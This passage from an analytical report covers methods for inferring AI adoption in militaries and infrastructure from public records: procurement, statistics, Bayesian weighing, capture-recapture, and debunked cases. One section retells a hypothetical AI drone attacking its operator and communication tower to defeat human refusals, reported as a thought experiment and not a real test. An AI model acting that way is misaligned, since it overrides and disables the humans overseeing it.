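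In August 2026 Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an assistant for the whole American nuclear industry that answers questions about regulations, technical reports and past problems at plants. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, and that Atomic Canyon hoped to begin piloting a troubleshooting assistant later in the year. Troubleshooting help is still advice, but it relates more directly to the equipment than a search of regulations does.

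"Fleetwide availability" means that plants can have the tool, whether or not they use it. IEEE Spectrum went further, reporting that suppliers had offered AI for nearly all of the 94 American reactors and that most of the offers had been accepted, according to extracts in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Another supplier, Nuclearn, says it has more than 65 American partners, but these include NuScale, which is still developing its reactors. IEEE Spectrum also reported that neither company's language models are involved in plant operations.

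AI that controls reactors is at an earlier stage. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, describes research with US national laboratories on automating reactor control, but doesn't show that any commercial plant uses AI to control its reactor.

The NRC concluded in October 2024 that its existing rules were generally sufficient for AI, after examining its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. Fierce Network's column *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* objects that the agency still has no AI-specific rules. Their absence can also make adoption harder to track, because a plant that adopts an advisory tool may have no reason to file anything about it. Atomic Canyon briefed the NRC on its plans voluntarily.

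### Outage reports on the California grid

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the high-voltage grid for most of the state. In July 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that CAISO would test Genie, a generative AI tool from the software company OATI, and that California would become the first US state to manage power outages with AI. The planned trial was much more modest than having software reroute electricity when a line fails, which is what "manage" suggests.

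CAISO's engineers were reading reports of equipment that was out of service or due for maintenance and looking for keywords. They entered the relevant items into other software that calculated how losing a line or transformer would affect the supply. Genie was meant to scan the reports and draft a summary. Like Neutron, it would help people find information, but a missed report could matter sooner because the engineers were planning for a grid already in operation.

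The article gives good evidence of a planned trial but not of routine use. CAISO said it might consider automating more of its work if the results were good. OATI's software could make some decisions by itself, but a product's abilities don't show what permissions a customer has given it.

CAISO already used software that came much closer to controlling equipment than Genie, which reads reports. Its market system calculates how much electricity power plants should produce and sends them new instructions every five minutes. The system relies mainly on mathematical optimisation, which many people wouldn't call AI, so a search for "AI" would find Genie but could miss the market system.

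Public filings are of limited help in tracking Genie further. CAISO files its market rules and charges with the federal energy regulator, but these filings don't have to list every program in the control room. Mandatory cybersecurity standards also require grid operators to identify their most important computer systems, but operators keep those lists confidential because they would help an attacker.

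### What a survey of operators can show

Official surveys can reach operators that never announce their use of AI. The EU's statistical office, Eurostat, publishes a yearly survey of roughly 150,000 businesses in all industries, including energy and water suppliers. It found that 20 per cent of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. These figures cover the whole economy, and the share among power or water companies may differ.

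The survey is large, but it is weak evidence of AI use in critical infrastructure. It excludes businesses with fewer than ten employees, and so misses some local suppliers. National statistical offices collect the answers, and response rates differ between countries. The person filling in the form may not know whether the company's industrial controllers contain AI. A company that uses AI only to write advertisements is counted as a user in the same way as one that uses it to run pumps. The survey does cover AI use in production, but at a power company that could mean scheduling staff or adjusting a turbine.

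### Europe's closed registers

The EU's AI Act could eventually produce better records, though mostly for officials. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways and aviation are not listed because they come under other EU safety laws.

The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. Its introductory text gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure, and excludes AI used only for cybersecurity. A document search tool like Neutron would probably fall outside the definition. It is less clear whether AI that runs a pump would. The introductory text describes safety components as parts that infrastructure can function without, which could exclude AI that the pump needs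 to work. But the main definition covers dangerous failures, so a regulator could reasonably include such AI.

The public will be able to search an EU database for many kinds of high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act requires high-risk AI in critical infrastructure to be registered at national level instead, and doesn't require governments to make those registers public. Suppliers must also report serious incidents to national authorities, within two days if the AI has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The Act doesn't require the authorities to publish the reports.

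These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments later backed a new date of 2 December 2027. An empty register in 2026 would therefore not show how much AI European utilities use. Even after the duties begin, systems already on the market may stay unregistered unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must eventually comply.

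### Records that operators are supposed to keep

In the December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners urge operators to list the AI in their industrial systems and any other components that depend on it. They also advise operators to require suppliers to disclose built-in AI and let customers switch off certain features. The lists would be very useful to researchers, but the guidance is voluntary and operators don't have to publish them. Some of the demands on suppliers might appear in public utilities' tenders, and a clause about built-in AI would at least suggest that the buyer expected to find some.

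The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. They prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent connection back into it. Claims that a tool is "separate from operations" would be much easier to judge if operators published which way the data flows.

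On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) and agencies from the four other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) released guidance on AI agents, which can act by themselves. It was the group's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). CISA described agents as increasingly common in "mission-critical environments", but this general judgement can't be used to work out how many power stations or waterworks use them. In a note for American water companies, Snow (2026) highlighted the advice to limit what agents are allowed to do and warned that agents' access to systems gives attackers new ways in.

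The December guidance also recommends that operators log an AI's actions under an identity separate from those of staff and other machines. After an accident, investigators could then tell whether a person or an AI had opened a valve. Without such logs, even an official accident report might be unable to show that AI was involved.

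## How reliable is each signal, and how should signals be combined?

No single kind of public record covers a system from first interest to daily dependence, so researchers have to combine several kinds. To do that, they need to know roughly how often each kind is misleading and whether it tends to overstate or understate adoption. The table gives rough judgements based on the cases described so far. "Delay" means the usual time between an event and its public record.

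| Signal | Stage it can show | Delay | Main false positive | Main false negative | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals | Request | Days | The buyer never signs a contract | The request is secret or goes only to chosen firms | Fairly easy |
| Award notice | Award | Weeks to months | The supplier never delivers | The AI is inside a product with an ordinary name | Moderate |
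| Budget document | Stated interest to deployment | Appears months before the spending | The legislature refuses, or managers relabel old work as AI | The budget line is classified | Moderate |
| AI use case inventory | Trial to routine use | Up to a year or more | Hardly anyone uses the listed tool | The agency is exempt or omits the tool | Fairly easy |
| Job advert | Trial to routine use | Often appears before the work | Nobody fills the job | The employer moves existing staff | Easy |
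| Patent application | Invention, before any stage of adoption | About 18 months | Nobody builds the invention | The inventor keeps it secret | Moderate |
| Official's statement | Any | None to several years | The speaker is boasting or hoping | Officials stay silent | Easy |
| Press report from unnamed sources | Trial to reliance | Weeks to years | The sources are wrong or have a grudge | Nobody talks | Moderate |
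| Court filing or audit | Deployment to reliance | Months to years | The agency has since dropped the system | Nobody sues or audits | Hard |
| Order to adopt or drop a system | Routine use or reliance | Days | Units ignore it or get exemptions | The order stays internal | Fairly hard |

Records are stronger evidence together when they are prone to different errors. The PLA could issue ten requests for software to control a drone swarm and still have received nothing. One request followed by an advert for someone to train the operators is better evidence of adoption. Orders and court filings are hard to fake because staff act on the orders and judges can punish false statements. Speeches are weaker evidence because a speaker risks little by exaggerating.

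### An accurate search with mostly wrong results

Researchers have to find records before they can weigh them. For illustration, a collection might contain 66,000 procurement records, about as many as CSET's 2020 collection, of which 1 per cent concern AI. A classifier (software that sorts records into categories) might find 90 per cent of the AI records and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the rest.

| | About AI | Not about AI | Total |
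|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 594 | 1,307 | 1,901 |
| Not flagged | 66 | 64,033 | 64,099 |
| Total | 660 | 65,340 | 66,000 |

The classifier flags 90 per cent of the true AI records (its recall), but only 594 of the 1,901 records it flags, or 31 per cent, are about AI (its precision). Although it labels 98 per cent of all records correctly, counting the flagged records would give nearly three times the true number of AI procurement records.

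The cause is the base rate, the share of true cases in the whole collection. Records about other things outnumber AI records by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false hits. If 10 per cent of the records concerned AI, the same classifier would have a precision of 83 per cent.

A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the count:

True records = (flagged records − false-positive rate × all records) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

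Here the correction gives (1,901 − 1,320) ÷ 0.88, or 660, which is right. But a researcher who assumed a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would get about 1,394. McFaul and colleagues published no error rates for their count of Chinese awards, so readers can't correct it this way.

Precision is fairly easy to measure. Reading 200 randomly chosen flagged records would estimate it to within about six percentage points. Recall is much harder to measure because missed records are so rare. Only about one in 970 unflagged records is about AI, so a researcher who read 500 of them would more likely than not find none, and might wrongly conclude that the search had missed nothing.

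False hits can also hide a trend. If the number of true AI records rose by half, from 660 to 990, the number of flagged records would rise by only 15 per cent, because most of those would still be false hits.

Comparisons between groups can be even less reliable. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that labelling errors can bias results even when accuracy is high and different labellers agree. A language model may, for example, make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others. Suppose that a navy and an air force each publish 10,000 notices, and that 100 of the navy's and 150 of the air force's concern AI. The model finds 90 per cent of the AI notices from each service, but it wrongly flags 3 per cent of the navy's other notices, perhaps because they mention sonar and targets, and only 1 per cent of the air force's.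 It would flag 387 navy notices and about 234 from the air force, making the navy look like the bigger buyer. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) calls such a reversal a "Type S error" if the difference is statistically significant under both the true labels and the model's.

### Adding up the evidence

Most claims about adoption rest on several pieces of evidence, none of which would be enough alone. Bayes' rule is a formula for how far each piece should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

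New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's tests of the theorem, gives the example of a country sending troops to a border. If an analyst thinks this is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double.

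Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a military headquarters uses a certain targeting aid. The researcher then finds three signals: a news article with a likelihood ratio of 3, a page on the supplier's website with a ratio of 2, and an officer's speech with a ratio of 4. If the three are independent, the researcher multiplies the ratios to get 24. This raises the odds to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent.

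Now suppose the journalist and the supplier were both repeating the speech. Their versions add no evidence, so the three signals have a combined ratio of 4. The odds become 1 to 1, a probability of 50 per cent. Real cases often fall between these extremes. If the journalist also rang someone at the headquarters, the combined ratio might be 10, for a probability of 71 per cent. The press reports about Claude in Venezuela may have overlapped in this way.

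In the 1970s, CIA analysts used Bayes' rule to follow the risk of war between Israel and its neighbours. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* explains that an analyst who thought two items overlapped was required to rate only one of them. This loses a little information when the overlap is partial, but it prevents the larger mistake of counting one source several times.

Schweitzer also gives an example of weak evidence, an Israeli finance minister's description of the economy as one of war and scarcity. In the example, the analyst puts the chance of such a remark at 99 per cent if Israel is planning an attack and 80 per cent if it isn't. The ratio of about 1.24 raises the probability of an attack from 10 to 12 per cent. A general's remark that AI will transform warfare probably has a similar ratio, because generals say this whether or not their forces have AI.

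The strength of a signal also depends on which alternative it is compared with. An advert for an instructor is much more likely if a headquarters uses a system than if it has no interest in one, but perhaps no more likely than if it is running a trial. Zlotnick describes a similar problem when a large country threatens a small one. By the time troops move to the border, analysts may have decided that the only alternative to invasion is extreme pressure. Troop movements are about equally likely under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Researchers can reduce this problem by splitting "not in use" into "no interest", "on trial" and "bought but idle".

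Evidence also loses value with time. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was defensive. Zlotnick points out that no analyst would treat such an assurance as permanent, since governments change their minds. Palantir's 2024 announcement about Claude is likewise weak evidence of what the Pentagon uses in December 2026, after an order to remove Claude.

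Ideally the ratios would come from counting known cases. If 30 per cent of systems in routine use had prompted an advert for an instructor, compared with 10 per cent of systems on trial, the ratio between those two stages would be 3. Without such counts, the ratios are educated guesses, and Schweitzer warned that people tend to treat numbers as more precise than they are. The starting probability is also a guess. If it were 5 per cent instead of 20, the same three independent signals would give a probability of 56 per cent instead of 86.

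The CIA's experience shows how hard it is to test the method. Schweitzer reported that it had generally been right, but its correct predictions were that no war would come. Nobody could tell how well it gave warning until one of the conflicts it was used to forecast happened.

### What finding nothing is worth

A failed search is also evidence that a system doesn't exist, though often weak evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a system exists, and that such a system would leave a public trace 30 per cent of the time. The researcher would find nothing in 70 per cent of cases if the system existed, and in every case if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.7, and the probability that the system exists falls only to 41 per cent.

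The result depends almost entirely on how often real systems leave traces. If they did so 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing would reduce the probability to 9 per cent. Finding nothing about a chatbot at a civilian agency that has to publish its AI uses should therefore be stronger evidence of absence than finding nothing about software in a nuclear bunker. But even a legal duty to publish doesn't guarantee a trace. The Small Business Administration went years without a public inventory.

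Searching more kinds of record helps if each could omit the system independently of the others. If three kinds each had a 30 per cent chance of revealing the system, finding nothing in any of them would lower the probability that it exists from 50 to 26 per cent. But one decision to classify a programme can remove it from contract notices, budgets and job adverts at once, in which case searching all three is little more informative than searching one.

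Measuring the trace rate by checking which records mentioned known systems would probably overestimate it, since people know about these systems partly because they left traces.

Concealment lowers the rate further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, bases its estimates for detecting data centres on the assumption that nobody is hiding them. If somebody is, even a facility with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can't be ruled out with full confidence. The study also uses chip supply to estimate the most that could be hidden. It traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the company that owns them. By its estimate, many of the others are also traceable, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. This method works for chips because factories make a finite number, but not for software, because anyone with a copy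 can install it again.

Schweitzer's analysts also rated the absence of further reports as evidence. When it seemed necessary, the coordinator asked how likely it was, if each hypothesis were true, that *only* the reported events would happen and be seen. Without that question, a list of news items leaves out events that did not happen.

### Estimating the systems nobody has found

Capture-recapture could in principle estimate the total number of AI systems from the overlap between two lists. Ecologists have long used the method to estimate the number of fish in a pond. They catch some, tag them, put them back, then catch a second batch and check how many are tagged. *Capture-Recapture Estimation of War Deaths*, by Jewell, Spagat and Jewell, describes how the method spread to counting people.

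Suppose, again for illustration, that a researcher has a list of 120 systems from contract notices and a list of 80 from press reports, with 32 systems on both. The contract notices caught 32 of the 80 systems in the press, or 40 per cent. If they caught 40 per cent of *all* systems, the total is 120 ÷ 0.4, or 300:

Estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ overlap = (120 × 80) ÷ 32 = 300

The two lists contain 168 different systems, so about 132 of the estimated 300 are on neither. Even if all the assumptions held, chance would leave a range of roughly 230 to 370 for the total.

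The biggest assumption is that being on one list doesn't make a system more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose journalists found 16 of the 32 shared systems by reading the contract notices. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls cases that pass directly between sources "precaptured". Removing those 16 from the press list leaves 64 systems on it, 16 of them shared, and raises the estimate from 300 to 480. Positive dependence of this kind inflates the overlap, which makes the estimated total too low.

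Negative dependence makes the estimate too high. A list of military contracts and the inventory of civilian agencies would share few systems because they cover different organisations, so the formula would wrongly imply a huge hidden population. Poor matching also inflates the estimate. Freiberger (2012), in *Counting deaths*, asks how a researcher can know whether William Smith, Bill Smith and Will Smith are one person. Software is at least as hard to match, as Maven's many names show. Missing eight of the 32 matches would raise the estimate from 300 to 400.

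Another problem is that some systems are easier to find than others. A famous product will probably appear on both lists, while a classified one may have no chance of appearing on either. The calculation therefore can't estimate how many systems leave no public record.

Using more lists helps a little. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three, since researchers need a third source to assess how far the other two depend on each other. In France, the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often also responsible for notifying other databases, so those sources are probably linked. With three lists, researchers can estimate the links between each pair, but they usually have to assume no further link among all three. Jones and colleagues show that referrals between sources often break this assumption. If the dependence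 cannot be corrected for, no formula can recover the total, according to *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024).

The method has passed at least one demanding test. In 2002, Patrick Ball and colleagues estimated from records of 4,400 deaths that 10,356 Kosovar Albanian civilians were killed in Kosovo between March and June 1999, with a range of 9,002 to 12,122. *Multiple Systems Estimation*, by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), compares this estimate with the Kosovo Memory Book, a later attempt to record every victim. In *Evaluation of the Database KMB*, Ball and Kruger (2015) checked the book's database against ten others and judged its list of 13,517 victims from 1998 to 2000 to be very close to complete. The totals cover different periods, and the book includes some soldiers, but the deaths follow a similar pattern over time and across regions.

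Ball worked on both the estimate and the evaluation, so an outside comparison is valuable. Freiberger reports that the economist Michael Spagat also found good agreement. But Kosovo had families and witnesses who wanted the deaths recorded, while the users of a secret military system have usually promised not to talk about it.

### Grading sources and stating confidence

Intelligence analysts have a standard system for recording how far they trust a report, the Admiralty Code, which Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) date to the 1940s. A letter from A (completely reliable) to F (cannot be judged) grades the source, according to the SANS Institute, a security training company. A number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 6 (cannot be judged) grades the information. Analysts grade the two separately because a reliable source can still pass on a mistake and an unreliable one can be right.

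A Marine Corps message telling units how to open accounts would get a high letter, since the Corps controls the accounts. A supplier's announcement may be reliable about whether a contract exists but much less reliable about how well the product works, so the supplier needs a grade for the specific subject as well as for its general honesty. Five newspapers repeating the announcement don't justify a 1, which requires independent confirmation.

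Analysts don't always keep the two grades separate. They tend to rate a trusted source's report as highly credible too. Zlotnick describes a related problem with Cuban refugees who said in 1962 that they had seen objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish would be inclined to dismiss the witnesses, and so discount evidence that should have changed the analyst's mind.

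US intelligence analysts must also distinguish how likely something is from how confident they are in that judgement. *ICD 203*, the analytic standards issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), ties confidence to the amount and quality of the evidence, the logic of the argument and the analyst's knowledge of the subject. The 2015 version uses "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" for 80 to 95 per cent.

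The 86 per cent in the earlier example would therefore be "very likely", but with low confidence, because it came from three guessed ratios and a guessed starting point. The chance that a fair coin lands heads is 50 per cent, but an analyst can state it with very high confidence. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, reports that agencies used the levels of confidence inconsistently because the standards did not define them.

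A claim about AI adoption is often more useful if the researcher also states what would change the judgement. Under ICD 203, analysts should do this where appropriate. For example, a researcher might write, with moderate confidence, that a command is very likely testing a system, and add that an order retiring the old procedure would be evidence that the command relies on the new system.

### Comparing estimates with later disclosures

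Only a few open-source estimates of government secrets have ever faced a check against the true figure. The best examples concern American nuclear warheads.

| Date of the total | Outside estimate | Official total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | 5,200 | 5,113 | 1.7% too high |
| September 2013 | 4,650 | 4,804 | 3.2% too low |
| September 2023 | 3,708 | 3,748 | 1.1% too low |

The first two comparisons come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile*. The third compares the estimate in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United States nuclear weapons, 2024*, published in May 2024, with the official figure in the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, published two months later.

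The 2009 result is the most impressive because the government had previously disclosed yearly totals only up to 1961. The Ploughshares Fund's *Disclosure of Nuclear Numbers Reveals Accuracy of NGO Experts* reports that the researchers' most recent estimate was 5,100, which was 13 too low. Kristensen's *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* notes that the estimate dated from February 2009, months before the date of the official count. Ploughshares had funded some of this work for over twenty years, but anyone can check the estimate against the official count.

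The later tests were easier because the researchers could start from official totals. They also show that an accurate estimate of a total can still give a poor estimate of how much that total has changed. The stockpile fell by 309 warheads between 2009 and 2013, but subtracting the 2013 estimate from the official 2009 total gives a fall of 463, which is 50 per cent too high.

Outside estimates of secret budgets have a more mixed record. The American intelligence budget that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 included $10.8 billion for the National Security Agency. A press estimate had been close, at about $10 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post*. But the CIA's budget of $14.7 billion "vastly exceeds outside estimates", The Independent reported. These estimates concerned the same government in the same year, so accuracy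 on one secret is not much of a guide to accuracy on another.

When a government discloses nothing, its critics can't settle their arguments. Schneider (2023) accuses the Federation of American Scientists of consistently undercounting Russian warheads. Russia hasn't published its total, and the Federation's accuracy on American warheads doesn't settle who is right about Russian ones. Even checking the estimates of American warheads depends on political decisions. The Pentagon refused the Federation's request for the 2018 total, and an official explained that earlier openness had not persuaded Russia to reciprocate.

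States' own intelligence has been tested more, although it draws on secret sources as well as public ones. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80 per cent of those that could be tested were correct, and accuracy improved greatly during the period as analysts learned from early failures. Analysts can learn this way only if they eventually find out whether they were right. Good Authority, summarising research on assessments of nuclear programmes, reports that agencies were more likely to misjudge countries that also produced nuclear energy. Agencies could misjudge AI programmes for a similar reason, since much AI software has both civilian and military uses.

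No comparable study seems to exist for military AI. The closest are audits of civilian AI inventories, done by auditors with inside access. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the fiscal 2022 inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. In March 2026 it found that the IRS's inventory also left out some of its AI uses. These audits are good evidence that inventories have gaps, but they don't test outsiders' estimates of what is missing. Researchers could prepare for such a test by publishing dated probability estimates for particular systems. If a court case or leak later revealed which systems were in use, anyone could check the estimates.

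## How have open sources misled, and what happens when records close?

Outside researchers have estimated the number of American nuclear warheads to within a few per cent, but in 2011 a university team prompted claims that China might have 3,000, about ten times the usual estimate. The table compares this mistake with two later ones about military AI. In all three cases, the original evidence was real but didn't support the conclusion.

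| Original evidence | What many people concluded | Correction | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 miles of Chinese tunnels and a number from blogs | China might have 3,000 warheads | China lacked the material to make that many | Mistaking capacity for contents, and repetition for confirmation |
| A UN report on drones that could attack without a data link | AI had killed people by itself in Libya | The report doesn't establish this | Mistaking a capability for its use |
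| A summary of a US colonel's talk | An AI drone had attacked its operator in a simulation | There was no simulation | Mistaking a hypothetical for an event |

### The tunnels and the 3,000 warheads

After a 2008 earthquake near the centre of China's nuclear weapons research, Phillip Karber, a Georgetown University professor and former Pentagon official, asked his students to look into reports of damage to the arsenal. They concluded that no weapon had gone off, but they also found videos of China's missile force digging tunnels. Karber said in NPR's *Team Ignites Debate Over China's Nuclear Tunnels* (2011) that their sources included two drama series from the missile force's own television studio. In December 2009 China announced that it had built 5,000 kilometres of tunnels.

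The students had found good evidence of tunnels, but not of what was inside them. Karber told NPR that Chinese writings called for about a mile between missiles in a tunnel, so 3,000 miles of tunnels might mean the arsenal was larger than people believed. But a country that hides its missiles has good reason to dig more tunnels than it needs to hold them, because an attacker then has to guess which ones to hit.

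Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, calculated that 3,000 thermonuclear warheads would require 9 to 12 tons of plutonium, and that China had about 1.8 tons, enough for 450 to 600. He estimated the arsenal at around 240 warheads. He also found that the study behind the 3,000 figure had counted all of China's missiles, including many that carried only conventional explosives. The study had identified a base for DF-31 nuclear missiles in a satellite image, but the roads there were too narrow for the launcher.

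Karber's presentations also included a figure of 2,350 warheads, supposedly from Chinese sources. In Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis describes how he and Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced it back:

1. In 1986 an American, Bradley Hahn, published estimates of China's arsenal in the magazine *Navy International*.
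2. *The Trend*, a Hong Kong dissident magazine, apparently copied Hahn's numbers in the 1990s with small changes.
3. A mathematics professor summarised the Hong Kong article on an internet forum and mistakenly attributed the numbers to a leaked Chinese military document.
4. Chinese bloggers repeated the summary.
5. Karber cited the bloggers.

An American estimate had thus come back to Washington as Chinese evidence. Someone who found the figure on several blogs could easily have mistaken them for independent sources. One blogger had noticed the similarity to Hahn's article. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue*, a later version of Karber's slide labelled the figure "PRC '95 data", but the blog post it cited named *The Trend* in its first sentence.

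Karber replied that he had never claimed to know how many warheads China had. He said the low estimates assumed China had stopped making nuclear material for weapons in 1991, and that outsiders had missed an underground reactor for 25 years. Those are fair reasons for uncertainty, and secret estimates can be wrong too. In 1984, for example, US military intelligence predicted that China would have 818 warheads by 1994, which Kristensen says never happened. But Lewis's extreme upper limit for all the plutonium-based warheads China had ever made was 700, so doubts about the materials did not come close to justifying an estimate of 3,000. Even after years of rapid growth, the Pentagon put China's arsenal at just over 600 in 2024.

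### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that dives at a target and explodes. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) published a 548-page report on breaches of the arms embargo. One paragraph describes government forces pursuing the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted the troops down, and that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

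According to Trimble's Aviation Week article *UN*, the passage went unnoticed until the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote about it in late May. Other publications then suggested that robots might have hunted people without human control for the first time.

The panel's wording is weaker than that. The "or" leaves open which weapons attacked the troops, and a drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one. The panel also didn't say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. James Vincent of The Verge made similar points in an article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

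Even careful accounts introduced new errors. Vincent wrote that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, but in the panel's report those words refer to air-defence systems. Trimble said that a footnote attributed the Kargu-2 claim to a single confidential source, but the footnote he evidently meant follows a later sentence about electronic jamming. A general note on that part of the report lists several kinds of source, including confidential military ones and social media, so readers can't tell which supports the drone claim.

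Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) cites Turkish military sources who said that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya several times, but that AI had not been allowed to choose the targets. The manufacturer, STM, also denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The military sources and STM both had an interest in these denials, but STM also had an interest in claiming, as its earlier advertising did, that the drone used machine learning against targets such as vehicles and people.

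The evidence supports deployment of the Kargu-2, but it doesn't show whether anyone used its autonomous mode. A witness might not have been able to tell either. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that an autonomous drone looks the same as a remotely controlled one, and that even taking the weapon apart may not show what it can do.

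### The simulation that never happened

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test of an AI drone to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London, according to PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*. In his account, the drone's task was to destroy missile sites, but a human made the final decision. Because its training had favoured destroying the sites, he said, the drone attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. After further training taught it not to attack the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

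The society put a summary of the talk on its website, and a screenshot spread online. The Air Force then told The War Zone that it had never run such a simulation, according to *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that on 2 June the society added a notice saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military.

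Hamilton's job made the story believable, since he would have known about such a test, but the only source was someone else's summary of his remarks. Before repeating it, a reporter could have asked for the name and date of the test or spoken to someone else who took part. Without any such details, there is little reason to doubt the correction, even though the Air Force had an obvious reason to want the story dropped. The thought experiment may still be a useful warning about how AI could pursue a badly chosen goal, but it is not evidence of what the Air Force had built.

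### Overstated AI and planted records

Suppliers exaggerate their use of AI because it helps them sell. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI. A military supplier's claims can be harder to check because its customers seldom publish test results. According to UNIDIR, a contractor's marketing claims about AI are often no more credible than a hostile government's assurance that humans control its weapons. Officials seeking money for a programme have much the same incentive to exaggerate.

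Replacing the word "AI" with a description of what the software does makes claims about AI easier to judge. A brochure could use "AI-powered targeting" to describe a drone that locks onto a moving object in its video, which is similar to older homing weapons, or one that decides which people to attack, which is quite different.

Governments can also deliberately publish false records. An invented tender costs little and might lead a rival to spend heavily on countering a system that doesn't exist. But fake tenders could also waste the time of the government's own suppliers and confuse its auditors, so publishing many of them would be awkward. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a successful fake looks like any other record.

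Selective disclosure is probably more common than outright invention. The Chinese missile force's dramas were accurate about uniforms and other details, according to Karber, but the force's studio chose what to show. A government that relies on hiding its missiles might also exaggerate the length of its tunnels. Zhang argues in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"* that the tunnels are meant to protect a small arsenal from a first strike. Exaggerating their length would serve that purpose if an enemy believed it.

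### How people react to being watched

People who know they are being watched can also change what observers see. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya found that people smuggling weapons by sea paused unloading during the 90 minutes of daylight each day when commercial satellites could see the ports, or worked only at night. They also used shipping containers to block the view. In response, the panel drew up a list of warning signs and treated a ship as suspicious only if it showed several of them.

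Research on China's military may have helped persuade the Chinese government to restrict access to data. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that China began restricting foreign access to databases "in earnest" after reports based on public information alarmed senior officials, as quoted in Schneider and Zhang's *China's Data Crackdown ChatGPT Crime* (2023). The Journal named CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). Their research topics included the Chinese military's use of AI. The restricted databases covered company registrations, patents and procurement documents, according to a summary of the Journal's reporting on investingLive, a financial news site.

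The think tanks can't have started the trend. MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* found that the share of top-level government documents that China published peaked at 88 per cent in 2015, four years before CSET opened, and fell to 68 per cent by 2022. Chinese officials were also worried about open-source research before CSET opened. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) reports that in 2018 the website of China's state secrets agency carried an article about foreign organisations mining public data. The think tanks' studies may well have hastened the restrictions, but privacy rules were among the other causes.

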